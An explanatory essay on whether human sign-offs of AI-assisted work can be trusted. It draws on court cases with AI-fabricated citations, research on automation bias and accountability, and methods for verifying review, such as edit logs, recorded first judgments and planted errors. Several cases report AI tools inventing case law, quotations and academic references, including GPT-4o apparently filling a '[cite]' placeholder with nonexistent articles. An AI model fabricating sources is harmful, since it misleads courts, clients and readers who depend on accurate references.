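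When several lawyers sign a document, each may assume that another has checked it. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, one lawyer added citations from ChatGPT to court papers, and two colleagues whose names also appeared on the papers did not check the additions. The judge publicly reprimanded all three for making false statements to the court, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. The judge did not suspend them, in light of an independent investigation that their firm had commissioned.

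In a Delaware case reported in November 2026, a local lawyer said he had received a filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its false citations. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the magistrate judge found that all three lawyers on the filing had violated professional rules but fined only the other two. The local lawyer's signature was a poor guide to whether he had checked the filing, but it did commit him to answering for it.

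### A prosecutor's changing explanation

The clearest example of a mistaken belief about one's own review comes from Rudy Renfer, an assistant US attorney who was representing the defendant in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* in North Carolina. One of his briefs contained fabricated quotations and misstated what earlier cases had decided. In a written reply, he said that he had "inadvertently included incorrect citations" and attributed the errors to filing an unfinished draft by mistake (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). His explanation of the errors did not mention AI.

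The court said it wanted to examine this explanation, among other things, and called Renfer to a hearing on 10 March 2026. There he said that he had accidentally overwritten an earlier version of the brief, panicked, used AI to rewrite it, and filed it thinking he had reviewed it. The magistrate judge criticised his lack of candour, and Renfer announced that he was resigning, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Lawyer Quits Before Judicial Scolding for AI Brief Error* (2026).

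The two explanations overlap, since a brief that nobody has reviewed is in a sense an unfinished draft. But the first left out the most important fact about where the quotations came from, which is that he had asked an AI to rewrite a lost brief. It seems unlikely that he forgot something so memorable. His stated belief that he had reviewed the brief is easier to explain as an honest mistake, because he had worked on an earlier version and people can confuse the draft they know with the one on the screen. It could also be an excuse, and only a record of when he opened the new version and what he changed could help settle the question.

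The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina did not need to settle how the authorities got into the brief to hold the lawyer accountable. Under its *Amended Order* (2026), a lawyer is responsible for the authorities he presents "regardless of how they came to appear in the brief."

### An expert declaration under penalty of perjury

Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies technology and deception, made a similar mistake as an expert witness. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a YouTuber and a state legislator challenged a Minnesota law against using deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) to influence elections. In November 2024, Hancock supported the state with a declaration on the dangers of deepfakes, which he stated under penalty of perjury was true and correct. The declaration cited two academic articles that do not exist and named the wrong authors for a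 third. The plaintiffs' lawyers noticed the problem when they could not find one of the articles.

In a second declaration, Hancock said he had used GPT-4o to help with research and drafting. He had written "[cite]" in his notes as a reminder to add a reference later, and he believed the model had treated it as an instruction and made up references. He stood by the substance of his opinions. His account is plausible and detailed, but he reconstructed it afterward. When he signed the first declaration, he evidently did not know that an AI had generated part of its reference list.

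The judge, Laura Provinzino, accepted that he had not meant to cite fake sources. But in January 2025 she excluded his declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected one, because the errors had destroyed his credibility with the court. She noted that he normally used software to check the references in his academic articles but had not done so for the declaration. The state's lawyers had not known about the fake citations either. Provinzino suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and what they did to verify the results.

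Hancock was an expert on the subject of the case, was writing under threat of a criminal penalty, and had a good checking routine that he used elsewhere. None of this prevented the false citations, probably because he had no reason to suspect them. His opinions may well have been his own, as he said, but his readers had to take that on trust because the references they needed to check his reasoning were partly invented.

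### Two federal judges

Judges have also withdrawn or replaced rulings they signed. On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. His order named plaintiffs who were not part of the case, misquoted the law and referred to cases that do not appear to exist, according to a Mississippi Today report quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties"* (2025). Wingate replaced the order after the state's lawyers pointed out the errors. That same week, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix, after a defence lawyer wrote that it contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of other cases.

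Wingate at first attributed the errors to clerical mistakes. Both judges gave fuller explanations in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley asked them whether AI had been involved, and Grassley published their replies. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order. Both said the draft had gone out before the usual review.

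If these accounts are right, the errors went uncaught because no careful review took place. An order issued in a judge's name looks the same on a public docket whether or not anyone reviewed it carefully. Neals said his office had banned such use of AI and had since put the rule in writing. Wingate added a second independent check of every draft and began requiring that printed copies of the cited cases be attached. The printed copies are useful because they leave some evidence that somebody at least retrieved the cases.

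Both judges were describing what their staff had done, so the public is relying on their accounts. The errors were discovered because the losing side in each case had a strong reason to read the ruling closely, while a winning lawyer is less likely to complain about a misquotation.

### What the number of cases leaves out

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps the best-known count of these incidents in a public database. According to Vaquill AI, on 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases worldwide in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, 1,492 of them in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database contained about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, roughly 90% of them written that year.

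The database therefore grew by about 155 cases a month in 2026, compared with an average of just over 50 decisions a month in 2025. Some of the new entries may be older decisions that Charlotin found later. The increase could mean that more people are filing invented citations, that courts and opponents are getting better at catching them, or both. Checking has become easier. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* offers an automated reference checker that he developed from the database.

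A case appears in the database only if someone noticed the problem, a court then mentioned it in a decision, and Charlotin learned of the decision. If half of all filings with invented material met these conditions, the 2,184 cases would represent about 4,400 filings, and if one in a hundred did, they would represent about 218,000. Nobody knows which is closer. Charlotin says that the database does not track the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations (quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*).

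Even the true number of bad filings would not be enough to calculate a failure rate. That also requires the number of filings whose signers used AI and checked the result properly, and those filings attract no attention. The database also includes people who represent themselves and have no professional training in checking a filing. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society excluded them from its analysis of American cases and warned that its sample became outdated almost immediately.

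The selection also favours invented citations because they are easy to check. No comparable test exists for a lawyer's claim that AI did not affect the choice of argument, or for a judge's claim to have reached a conclusion before reading a clerk's AI-assisted draft. How often such claims are wrong therefore cannot be inferred from Charlotin's total.

The insurer cases are also not a random sample, since they began with former employees and leaked documents. The ICO's findings come closest to one, because the regulator approached employers without waiting for something to go wrong. But those employers had agreed to talk, and some that it contacted had already stopped automating their recruitment. Employers with more to hide may have declined, while the ICO may have been most likely to approach those using the most automation. The share of mistaken employers could therefore be higher or lower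 in the wider economy than among those the ICO saw.

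## What a signature achieves when the self-report may be wrong

Several courts in these cases held a lawyer answerable without establishing how false material got into a brief. A signature can therefore be useful even when the signer's account of their own part is wrong. Its usefulness depends on its purpose, and people who defend or criticise sign-offs have different purposes in mind.

### Taking on liability

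One defence of sign-offs is that a signature settles who is accountable if something goes wrong, so its accuracy as a report hardly matters. Contract law contains a strong version of this idea. In the English case *L'Estrange v F Graucob* (1934), a café owner signed an order for a cigarette machine that did not work. Small print that she had not read excluded the usual warranties. The High Court ruled on appeal that she was bound by it, because people who sign a contract are bound by its terms even if they have not read them, unless the other side used fraud or misrepresentation.

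The argument applies quite well to AI-assisted work. A patient or an opposing party cannot see how a doctor or lawyer used AI, and making them prove it would be unfair. The signer chose to use the draft, could have checked it or refused to sign, and can buy insurance. A rule that does not depend on the signer's memory is also hard to evade. Rule 11, for instance, makes no exception for lawyers who sincerely but wrongly believe they checked a filing.

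This works when the signature only has to bind the signer, but not when the factual claim removes someone else's protection, as in the UK test of meaningful human involvement. Suppose an employer rejects 1,000 applicants and says that a manager considered them all, when the manager only glanced at 700 of them. Those 700 were entitled to be told about the automated decision and to ask for a human to review it, and they get neither even if the manager is willing to answer for the result.

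The exemption in Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act has the same problem. It requires human review as well as editorial responsibility, and lawmakers would have had no reason to require both if accepting responsibility were enough to avoid the AI label.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that such rules reward vague claims about a "human in the loop". They add that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, gave companies another reason to make such claims because it would have excluded systems in which a human played a role.

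A defender of the liability argument could reply, correctly, that the law should punish organisations for false claims of human involvement. But under such a law accuracy still matters, and someone must be able to show that a claim was false.

### Whether accountability makes people check

A signature might also improve the work, if people who expect to answer for a result check it more carefully. People sometimes follow an automated aid even when more reliable information contradicts it. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a simulated flying task in which students knew that their gauges were always accurate and that an automated aid was not. When the aid gave six instructions that the gauges contradicted, students followed 3.92 of them on average, and 23% followed all six.

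In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces this bias, also with a flight simulation. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems that the aid had failed to report, and followed fewer of its wrong instructions, than those who did not. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, a small experiment with 52 students, also suggests that accountability helps. In a simulated combat identification task, only the students who were not held accountable made more errors when their aid was right 60% of the time than when it was right 80% of the time.

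Results are less encouraging for professionals and newer tasks. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights, and making the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did make fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards. Feeling accountable may have made those pilots more careful, or pilots who are already careful may be more likely to feel accountable.

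The experiment closest to a modern sign-off is *Check the box!* (2023). Its 93 participants, mostly students, each chose five of ten applicants for two jobs, using a dashboard that rated the applicants. For each job, the researchers built three mistakes into the dashboard, which participants could find only by opening the applicants' detail pages. One group received basic instructions. Another also read that Article 22 of the GDPR obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to explain their reasoning. A third group read instead that similar systems make errors.

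| Measure | Basic instructions | Told they were responsible | Warned about errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt responsible because of the GDPR (1 to 5) | 2.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Most detailed applicant pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 10.5 | 15.2 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first job (out of 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Own rating of decision quality (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.3 |

Reminding people of their legal duty made them feel more responsible but did not reliably make them check more. The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking. With about 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of responsibility. The estimated effect on the number of detailed pages ranges from about four fewer to eight more than with basic instructions. Participants in a laboratory experiment may also feel observed and accountable whatever the instructions say.

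Neither message reliably improved the choices, perhaps because the task was easy. But people warned about errors rated their decisions clearly higher than the group given basic instructions did. The higher rating may be partly justified, since two of the four questions behind it were about how thoroughly they had checked. Still, the result shows how people who check more can believe they decided better when they didn't.

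Whether accountability works seems to depend on how it is set up. *Check the box!* cites older research in which performance improved when people had to answer for how they reached a decision, but not when they had to answer for its outcome. A signature usually makes people answer for the outcome. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) cites a review which found that accountability generally works best when people learn of it before deciding and do not know what their audience thinks. If a signature box first appears when the work is finished, people learn of it after they have made their decisions.

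Accountability can backfire when people know what their audience wants. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that anticipating a third party's preferences sometimes leads to worse decisions. The UnitedHealth staff reportedly had a goal of staying within 1% of the algorithm's projection, which made them highly accountable for agreeing with it.

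The incentive also depends on the chance of being caught. Let e be the share of drafts with a serious error, c the share of those errors that checking catches, d the chance that an uncaught error leads to a complaint, and L what a complaint costs the signer. The expected saving from checking one draft is

e × c × d × L.

Suppose 3% of drafts contain a serious error, checking catches a third of them, one uncaught error in 50 leads to a complaint, and a complaint costs a doctor $10,000. Checking then saves the doctor 0.03 × ⅓ × 0.02 × $10,000 = $2 per draft, which pays for one minute of the doctor's time at $120 an hour. A doctor who believes that only 1% of drafts contain errors would expect to save 67 cents, which pays for 20 seconds. These figures are invented and leave out the doctor's concern for the patient, which is probably a stronger motive. But they suggest why fear of liability may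 make people more careful about citations, which an opponent can look up, than about claiming that AI did not affect a decision, which hardly anyone can disprove.

### Whether signing makes people honest

Signing might also discourage lying, and for several years moving the signature seemed a simple way to strengthen this effect. In 2012, Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. In two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, people reported their earnings and travel expenses on a tax form and were paid accordingly. Those who signed first cheated less. In a field experiment, 13,488 car insurance customers reported their odometer readings. Those who signed first reported driving about 2,400 more miles, which made them seem more honest because low mileage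 can mean a cheaper policy. Governments around the world spent time and money putting the idea into practice.

Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, reported six new studies with 5,794 participants and found no benefit from signing first. All five of the original researchers were co-authors. One of the studies repeated the first tax-form experiment with 1,235 people and did not find the large effect reported in 2012. Kristal and colleagues also pointed out that the two groups of insurance customers had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, which would be very unlikely if the groups were random.

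The following year, the research blog Data Colada reported that somebody had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper. Data Colada's *Clusterfake* later raised doubts about the data from the first laboratory experiment.

The failed replication tested whether it matters where people sign. Kristal and colleagues say they do not have enough evidence to tell whether signing helps at all. Two experiments found no difference between signing at the bottom and not signing, but in an unpublished one, people who signed first cheated less than people who saw no declaration. Other laboratory studies suggest that explicitly promising in advance to be honest can reduce cheating.

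Even a declaration that worked perfectly would have a limited effect on sign-offs. People in these experiments cheated for money and mostly knew the correct answer. A declaration might persuade a student to admit using AI, but it cannot help a consultant who has forgotten which ideas the AI supplied.

### Blame without control

A signature can also put blame on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares some human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", who had limited control over what the system did.

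One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators in the control room shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early news reports blamed human error. But a valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe where the accident began. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that the public blamed them for far more than they controlled.

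An AI sign-off could put a clinician or caseworker in a similar position, particularly if the employer chose the tool and set the workload. Historical cases cannot show how often this happens, but experiments can test whether people tend to blame the human in a team with AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a colleague, and some imagined being the employee. Participants then learned that the team had made a mistake and used a slider to divide the responsibility between its two members.

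| Mistake | Whose share | Paired with AI | Paired with a person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (Study 1) | Participant's own | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| Falsified client information (Study 2) | Another employee's | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| Wrong file numbers (Study 2) | Another employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| Loans too large to repay (Study 3) | Participant's own | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
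| Discrimination (Study 4) | Another employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| Discrimination (Study 4) | Participant's own | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

The shares are out of 100, with differences calculated before rounding. For falsified information, the article gives 64.6 in one place and 65.6 in another, but only 64.6 fits its overall result for that study.

In every comparison, people assigned the human more of the responsibility when the partner was an AI, by about 10 points on average, even when this meant blaming themselves. In the second study, participants saw the human as having more autonomy than the AI, and this accounted statistically for a little under half of the effect.

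The slider may explain part of the result. It had a human at one end and an AI or a second human at the other, with no place for the bank's managers or the software vendor. Someone who thinks software cannot be responsible for anything had to blame the employee, even if they would rather have blamed the vendor. Answers also varied more when the partner was an AI, so participants disagreed about how much blame software can carry. The studies were not preregistered, and nobody in them had actually lost a loan or a job.

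In *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*, Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026) found that, among 48 participants, those who believed more strongly that automation is perfect blamed the human analyst less and the AI more. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the blame a signer receives depends partly on what the audience believes about AI.

Overseers can feel differently about their responsibility. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, each with six possible actions. An AI aid left some participants all six and others only four, two or one, blocking actions it classed as unsafe. Everyone could also reject all the actions. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

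Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, and had made the best decisions in the earlier rounds. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six, but decided no more accurately. The aid therefore improved safety only when it left people no choice. Although participants with one action felt less responsible themselves, they did not hold the system's developer more responsible.

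Faas and colleagues argue that the restriction can weaken a person's actual moral responsibility as well as their sense of it. On a standard philosophical account, people are responsible for a bad outcome only if they helped to cause it and understood the situation well enough. An aid that blocks every action but one weakens the person's causal role, and participants with one option also reported understanding less. Designers might be tempted to add a useless second option so that the overseer appears to have a choice, which could preserve the feeling of responsibility without giving the person any real control.

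This matters for sign-offs because many offer only a single button. The signer can refuse to press it, but the drone overseers could also refuse and did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Refusing is a poor substitute for being able to change the result if it only makes a patient wait longer or lets a deadline pass.

### Cover for flawed tools

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes the most general case against relying on a human signature. Such policies depend on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, and Green found little evidence that they can. Requiring oversight then reassures the public without protecting it. In words quoted by Wilson and colleagues, it can "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". An agency can justify a tool it could not otherwise defend by saying that a person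 will catch the mistakes, and can then blame that person for the mistakes that get through.

Some evidence supports Green's premise. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than 100 studies, in which humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in tasks where the AI was better than the human. A signer can make decisions worse by overruling a better tool, and doesn't change the decisions at all if they never overrule it.

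The premise is too broad if it means that people cannot oversee AI at all. Intensive care doctors in one of the simulations would have stopped most of the dangerous recommendations. Green's further claim, that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt tools they would otherwise reject, is harder to test because it requires knowing what an agency would have done without the rule. In a related example, the British employers omitted safeguards because they believed a manager was deciding, but this does not show that the belief led them to buy the tools.

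The main reply to Green is that removing the signature may leave nobody answerable. Software cannot pay compensation or lose a licence, a contract may protect its developer, and an agency can say that no employee made the decision. In *Smith v. Polk*, nobody established where the fabricated quotations came from, but the court still had a lawyer to question and warn. A named professional can also refuse to sign, which gives them some power to resist a bad tool.

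This is a good reason to require that someone answer for each decision, but it need not be the person who clicked. The law can make the organisation liable for its system's mistakes whether or not an employee reviewed them. Green's proposal also places the burden on the organisation. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and submit both to public review. But if only the organisation is liable, a large agency may treat compensation as a running cost while no individual feels obliged to object. An employer could reasonably accept liability for the tool and still ask professionals to sign for the part they control.

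### Which arguments need an accurate self-report

The liability argument does not depend on an accurate self-report, provided that the signature only determines who answers for the result. The self-report does need to be accurate wherever a claim of human review or involvement removes a label, an explanation or a right to challenge the decision.

The incentive argument doesn't depend on an accurate report either, because the benefit comes from what people do before they sign. It does depend on a realistic chance that someone else will discover poor checking. Signers also have to judge their own error rate reasonably well, or they will think checking is hardly worth the time. The claim that signing makes people more honest is more limited, because an honest statement is accurate only if the signer knows the facts.

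Elish's argument depends on an accurate account of who controlled what, and the signature can distort that account. An employee who signs a statement that a decision reflects their independent judgement creates evidence against themselves if they later say a target or a one-button screen left them no choice. They may have believed the statement when they signed it.

Green's argument does not depend on signers being accurate, and it gets stronger the more often they are wrong. Those who reply that someone must be answerable need only ask that a person or an organisation accept responsibility, which either can do without claiming to know how far AI shaped the decision.

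## Ways to establish the human role without relying on memory

Where the accuracy of a sign-off matters, an organisation can collect evidence while people work instead of asking them about it afterwards.

Asking people how they generally use AI, rather than where each idea came from, does not solve the problem of memory. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) suggests that many people do not know even roughly how they use it. Its 52 participants described their use and then donated their chat histories. Only 12 had correctly named the role they most often gave AI. They were especially likely to overlook using it as an "oracle" on subjective personal questions. In 48% of cases where such a role was among a participant's three most common uses, the participant left it out of their account or placed it near the bottom, compared with 17% for other roles. The sample was small, and participants may have understood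 the roles differently from the researchers.

### Logs of prompts and inserted text

A writing tool can support a source claim by recording where text comes from as it arrives. HaLLMark, a prototype described in *The HaLLMark Effect* (2023), keeps every prompt a writer sends to GPT-4, highlights GPT-4's text in the document and links it to the prompt. If the writer rewrites part of a passage, the software removes the highlight from that part and counts it as the writer's own.

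Thirteen creative writers each wrote one short story with HaLLMark and one with an ordinary chat window beside the text. AI-written text made up 3.5% of the HaLLMark stories and 13.7% of the others, although writers sent about as many prompts asking for new content in both. They may have relied on the AI less when they could see its share, and may also have reworded more of its text, which removed that text from the count. One writer said that watching the highlighted percentage encouraged them to modify the AI's text. If others did the same, the display made the log a worse guide to where the text came from.

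Newer tools try to produce evidence that outsiders can use. Humanly (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records typing, pasting and use of a built-in AI assistant, then issues a certificate with a replay of the session. A cryptographic signature lets readers check whether anyone has altered the certificate's main contents. This is better evidence than an AI detector's result for the finished text.

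A writer could cheat by having an AI agent type the text into the editor, so Humanly also checks for unnatural typing. In a test, its detector caught 17 of 20 sessions typed by an agent and wrongly flagged none of 17 typed by people. With so few human sessions, the true rate of false alarms could still be nearly 20%. A writer can defeat the system more simply by reading AI text on a phone and typing it in by hand. Humanly records when the writer leaves its window but not where they go, and Zhu and colleagues say that a certificate cannot rule out outside help.

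Writers can also state what they want from the AI as they work. *Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) describes Reactant, a tool that lets writers put each request, such as shortening a paragraph or adding a citation, next to the passage it concerns. An agent carries out the request, and the software stores the request's exact wording along with the text before and after, so writers don't have to remember later whether the AI proofread a paragraph or wrote it.

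Xiao used Reactant on the paper that describes it. The introduction's history contains 62 versions, of which 38 came from recorded requests and 23 from changes made outside the tool. The history doesn't show whether the author typed those outside changes or pasted them from another chatbot. Three colleagues also used Reactant for more than four months. One traced a puzzling passage in a student's paper to a vague instruction that had also led the agent to change a second file. These examples are useful, but Xiao did not test whether people with such a record describe their role more accurately than people without one.

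### Why the log does not show who had the idea

Even a complete log of the text does not establish who supplied the thinking. If a consultant reads an AI's suggestion and rewrites it in their own words, the log will show only human typing. It will show mostly AI text if the consultant arrives with a finished plan and asks the AI to write it up. A detailed prompt will reveal that plan, but a prompt like "draft some options" will not, even if the consultant then picks the option they already had in mind.

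HaLLMark's developers tried to detect AI influence automatically, by measuring how closely rewritten text resembled the AI's, but found the methods too unreliable. They let writers mark influenced passages by hand instead, and writers marked about 3% of the text. That figure is also self-reported, but writers marked the passages during the session, when their memory was fresh.

In *Who Shaped What?*, Sahni, Dierk and colleagues (2026) had twenty participants edit images with an AI that suggested changes, note who had contributed what, and then review the logged history of each part of the image, so they could compare it with their own view. Reviewing it reminded them of steps they had forgotten but did not always change whom they credited. Similar histories could result from a participant pushing the AI towards an idea they already had or exploring a direction the AI proposed. Earlier AI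 suggestions also influenced edits that participants later began themselves, yet the software gave those edits its highest score for human involvement.

According to *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), systems seldom track who contributed what once a user and an AI have formed an intention together. It would help to record the source of each suggestion and to have people write down their own ideas before they open the chat. A dated note is good evidence that an idea came first, but a missing note does not prove that it didn't, because people also have ideas they do not write down. Zindulka and colleagues advise teachers and reviewers to ask for logs, but not to demand certainty about ideas when certainty is impossible.

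### Recording a first judgment

For influence claims, the most direct method is to hide the AI's answer until the person has saved their own. The saved answer stands in for D₀, the decision without AI. Radiologists call this method the second-reader approach, and many approved AI products use it, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*.

A judgment recorded before the AI's recommendation appears can show that the AI did not influence a decision, as well as that it did. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants had to decide before a countdown ended whether patients needed treatments such as a blood transfusion. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, 34 final answers agreed with it. In 26 of those cases, the participant had already chosen the wrong answer before seeing the recommendation, which the final answers alone would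 not show. In two, the participant switched to the wrong answer afterwards. In the other six, the participant had not answered beforehand, so it is unknown what they would have chosen without the recommendation.

For numerical estimates, the record also shows how far people move towards the AI's answer. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) moved, on average, about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's. They moved towards it whether or not this made them more accurate, and they moved further under time pressure.

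If a person changes their answer after seeing advice, that is good evidence that the advice influenced them, but not proof, because people sometimes change their minds on a second look. An organisation can estimate how often that happens by choosing a random share of cases and asking for a second answer in them without showing any advice. The first judgment is still valuable without this check, as Ryan and colleagues' survey of physicians showed.

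The main drawback is the extra time. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of studies on finding lung nodules in CT scans, estimates that reading first and then checking the AI's marks adds about 78 seconds per scan. This is a large increase, since unaided readings mostly took two to four minutes. But the estimate comes from only three studies, and its 95% interval runs from 58 seconds saved to 213 seconds added. The method also suits single decisions better than documents. A doctor can record a diagnosis in advance, but recording every choice in a clinical note would mean writing the note.

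Reading a scan before seeing the AI's result may protect a radiologist in court. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 jurors sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. One of the researchers told AJMC (2026) that practices face a trade-off between reading time and legal risk.

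A radiologist who knows that a recorded first reading looks good to a jury may be tempted to glance at the scan, enter "normal" and wait for the AI. The software should therefore also record how long the first answer took, though that is weak evidence of how hard the person thought.

### Withholding the AI in random cases

An organisation can also hide the AI's output in a random sample of cases and compare the decisions with those made when people saw it. The software should still store its output for the sampled cases, so that researchers can see how often people agree with advice they have not seen.

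Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial of this kind at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge had to choose between requiring cash bail and releasing the arrested person without payment. In a random subset of cases, the judge saw risk scores and a recommendation from a simple algorithm based on age and criminal history. The counts they published give these rates:

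| Cash bail imposed | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Where the algorithm recommended cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Where it recommended release without payment | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |

The judge agreed with the algorithm 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation (standard error 2.0), even though the overall rate of cash bail hardly changed. Looking only at the overall rate could have hidden this effect. If the judge had signed a statement in every case with a recommendation that it made no difference, at least about five in every 100 statements would have been false by these estimates, though the trial cannot show which ones. The effect is fairly small, in line with *Man and Machine* (2026), a review that found such tools have at most modest effects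 on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

Random withholding works best for claims about a group or a policy, such as "this tool does not drive our decisions". Even with 1,891 cases, the 95% interval for the change in agreement ran from about 2 to 10 points. A doctor who handles a few dozen similar cases a year could never get a useful estimate of their own susceptibility this way.

The comparison can also mislead if people change as they get used to the AI. Suppose doctors are right 70% of the time before using a tool and 80% with it. After a year of relying on it, they are still right 80% of the time with it, but only 60% when it is hidden. Withholding the tool at that point suggests that it adds 20 points, but the gain over never having had it is 10. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274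 randomised trials dealt with such adaptation. Wang and Baiocchi recommend giving some people the tool throughout, others never, and starting or stopping it at different times for the rest.

The same problem makes the sentence "I would have decided the same without the AI" ambiguous. It could refer to what the doctor would decide today if the screen were blank, or to what a doctor who had never used the tool would decide. Withholding the tool from an experienced user tests only the first meaning.

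If the AI is good, withholding it also gives some patients worse care, which is hard to justify for long once a benefit is clear. The comparison fails if doctors who can't see the approved tool use a chatbot on their phones instead.

### Time and edit logs

Logs of what a reviewer opened, how long they spent and what they changed are easy to collect because most software can record them automatically. They help check a person's claim to have done a review, mainly by showing when the review could not have happened.

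Logs can also show how an AI's label affects attention. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in a large breast-screening programme spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it left unclassified. Radiologists may be meant to spend less time on easy cases, and normal scans may be quicker to read even without a label. The researchers could not measure reading times in the group without AI. But a radiologist who attests to reading every scan with equal care could check that belief against the log.

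People could easily meet a minimum reading time without reading, by leaving the page open. Requiring edits would be no better, as the simulation with messages to patients showed.

### Planted errors

Planted errors are a stricter test of review, and airport security has long used them. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and immediately shows the screener whether they noticed. A hospital could do the same by inserting wrong doses or deleting warnings in a few AI drafts.

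Suppose a doctor catches 13 of 20 planted errors. The estimated catch rate is 13 ÷ 20 = 65%, but with only 20 errors luck plays a large part. The 95% interval runs from roughly 41% to 85%, so the doctor may be missing more than half of all errors or only about one in seven. The half-width of the interval is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n),

where p is the catch rate and n is the number of planted errors. Because of the square root, an interval half as wide takes about four times as many errors. The table shows exact intervals for reviewers who all catch 65%. It also shows how long the test would take if a doctor reviewed 40 drafts a day and one in 50 contained a planted error.

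| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 41% to 85% | 25 |
| 40 | 26 | 48% to 79% | 50 |
| 100 | 65 | 55% to 74% | 125 |
| 400 | 260 | 60% to 70% | 500 |

The number of errors needed depends on how the result will be used. If a hospital expects its doctors to catch 80% of errors, catching 13 out of 20 is compatible with that standard, but catching 65 out of 100 is clearly below it. Even a doctor who catches all 20 could have a true miss rate of one in six. The message simulation was informative about its 20 physicians as a group but almost useless for judging any one of them, because each faced only four errors. A physician who caught one of the four could have had a true catch rate anywhere between about 1% and 81%.

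A hospital can learn about its doctors as a group much faster than about any one doctor. If 20 doctors each face 20 planted errors, the hospital gets 400 results in 25 working days, though the interval will be somewhat wider than in the table because doctors differ.

The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors got through. If a doctor with a 65% catch rate corrected 26 genuine errors in a month, the drafts probably contained about 26 ÷ 0.65 = 40, of which 14 went out. With the interval from 20 planted errors, the number that went out could be from about 5 to 37. The estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the genuine ones, which is difficult to ensure because a misspelt drug name is easier to invent than a plausible failure to ask about chest pain.

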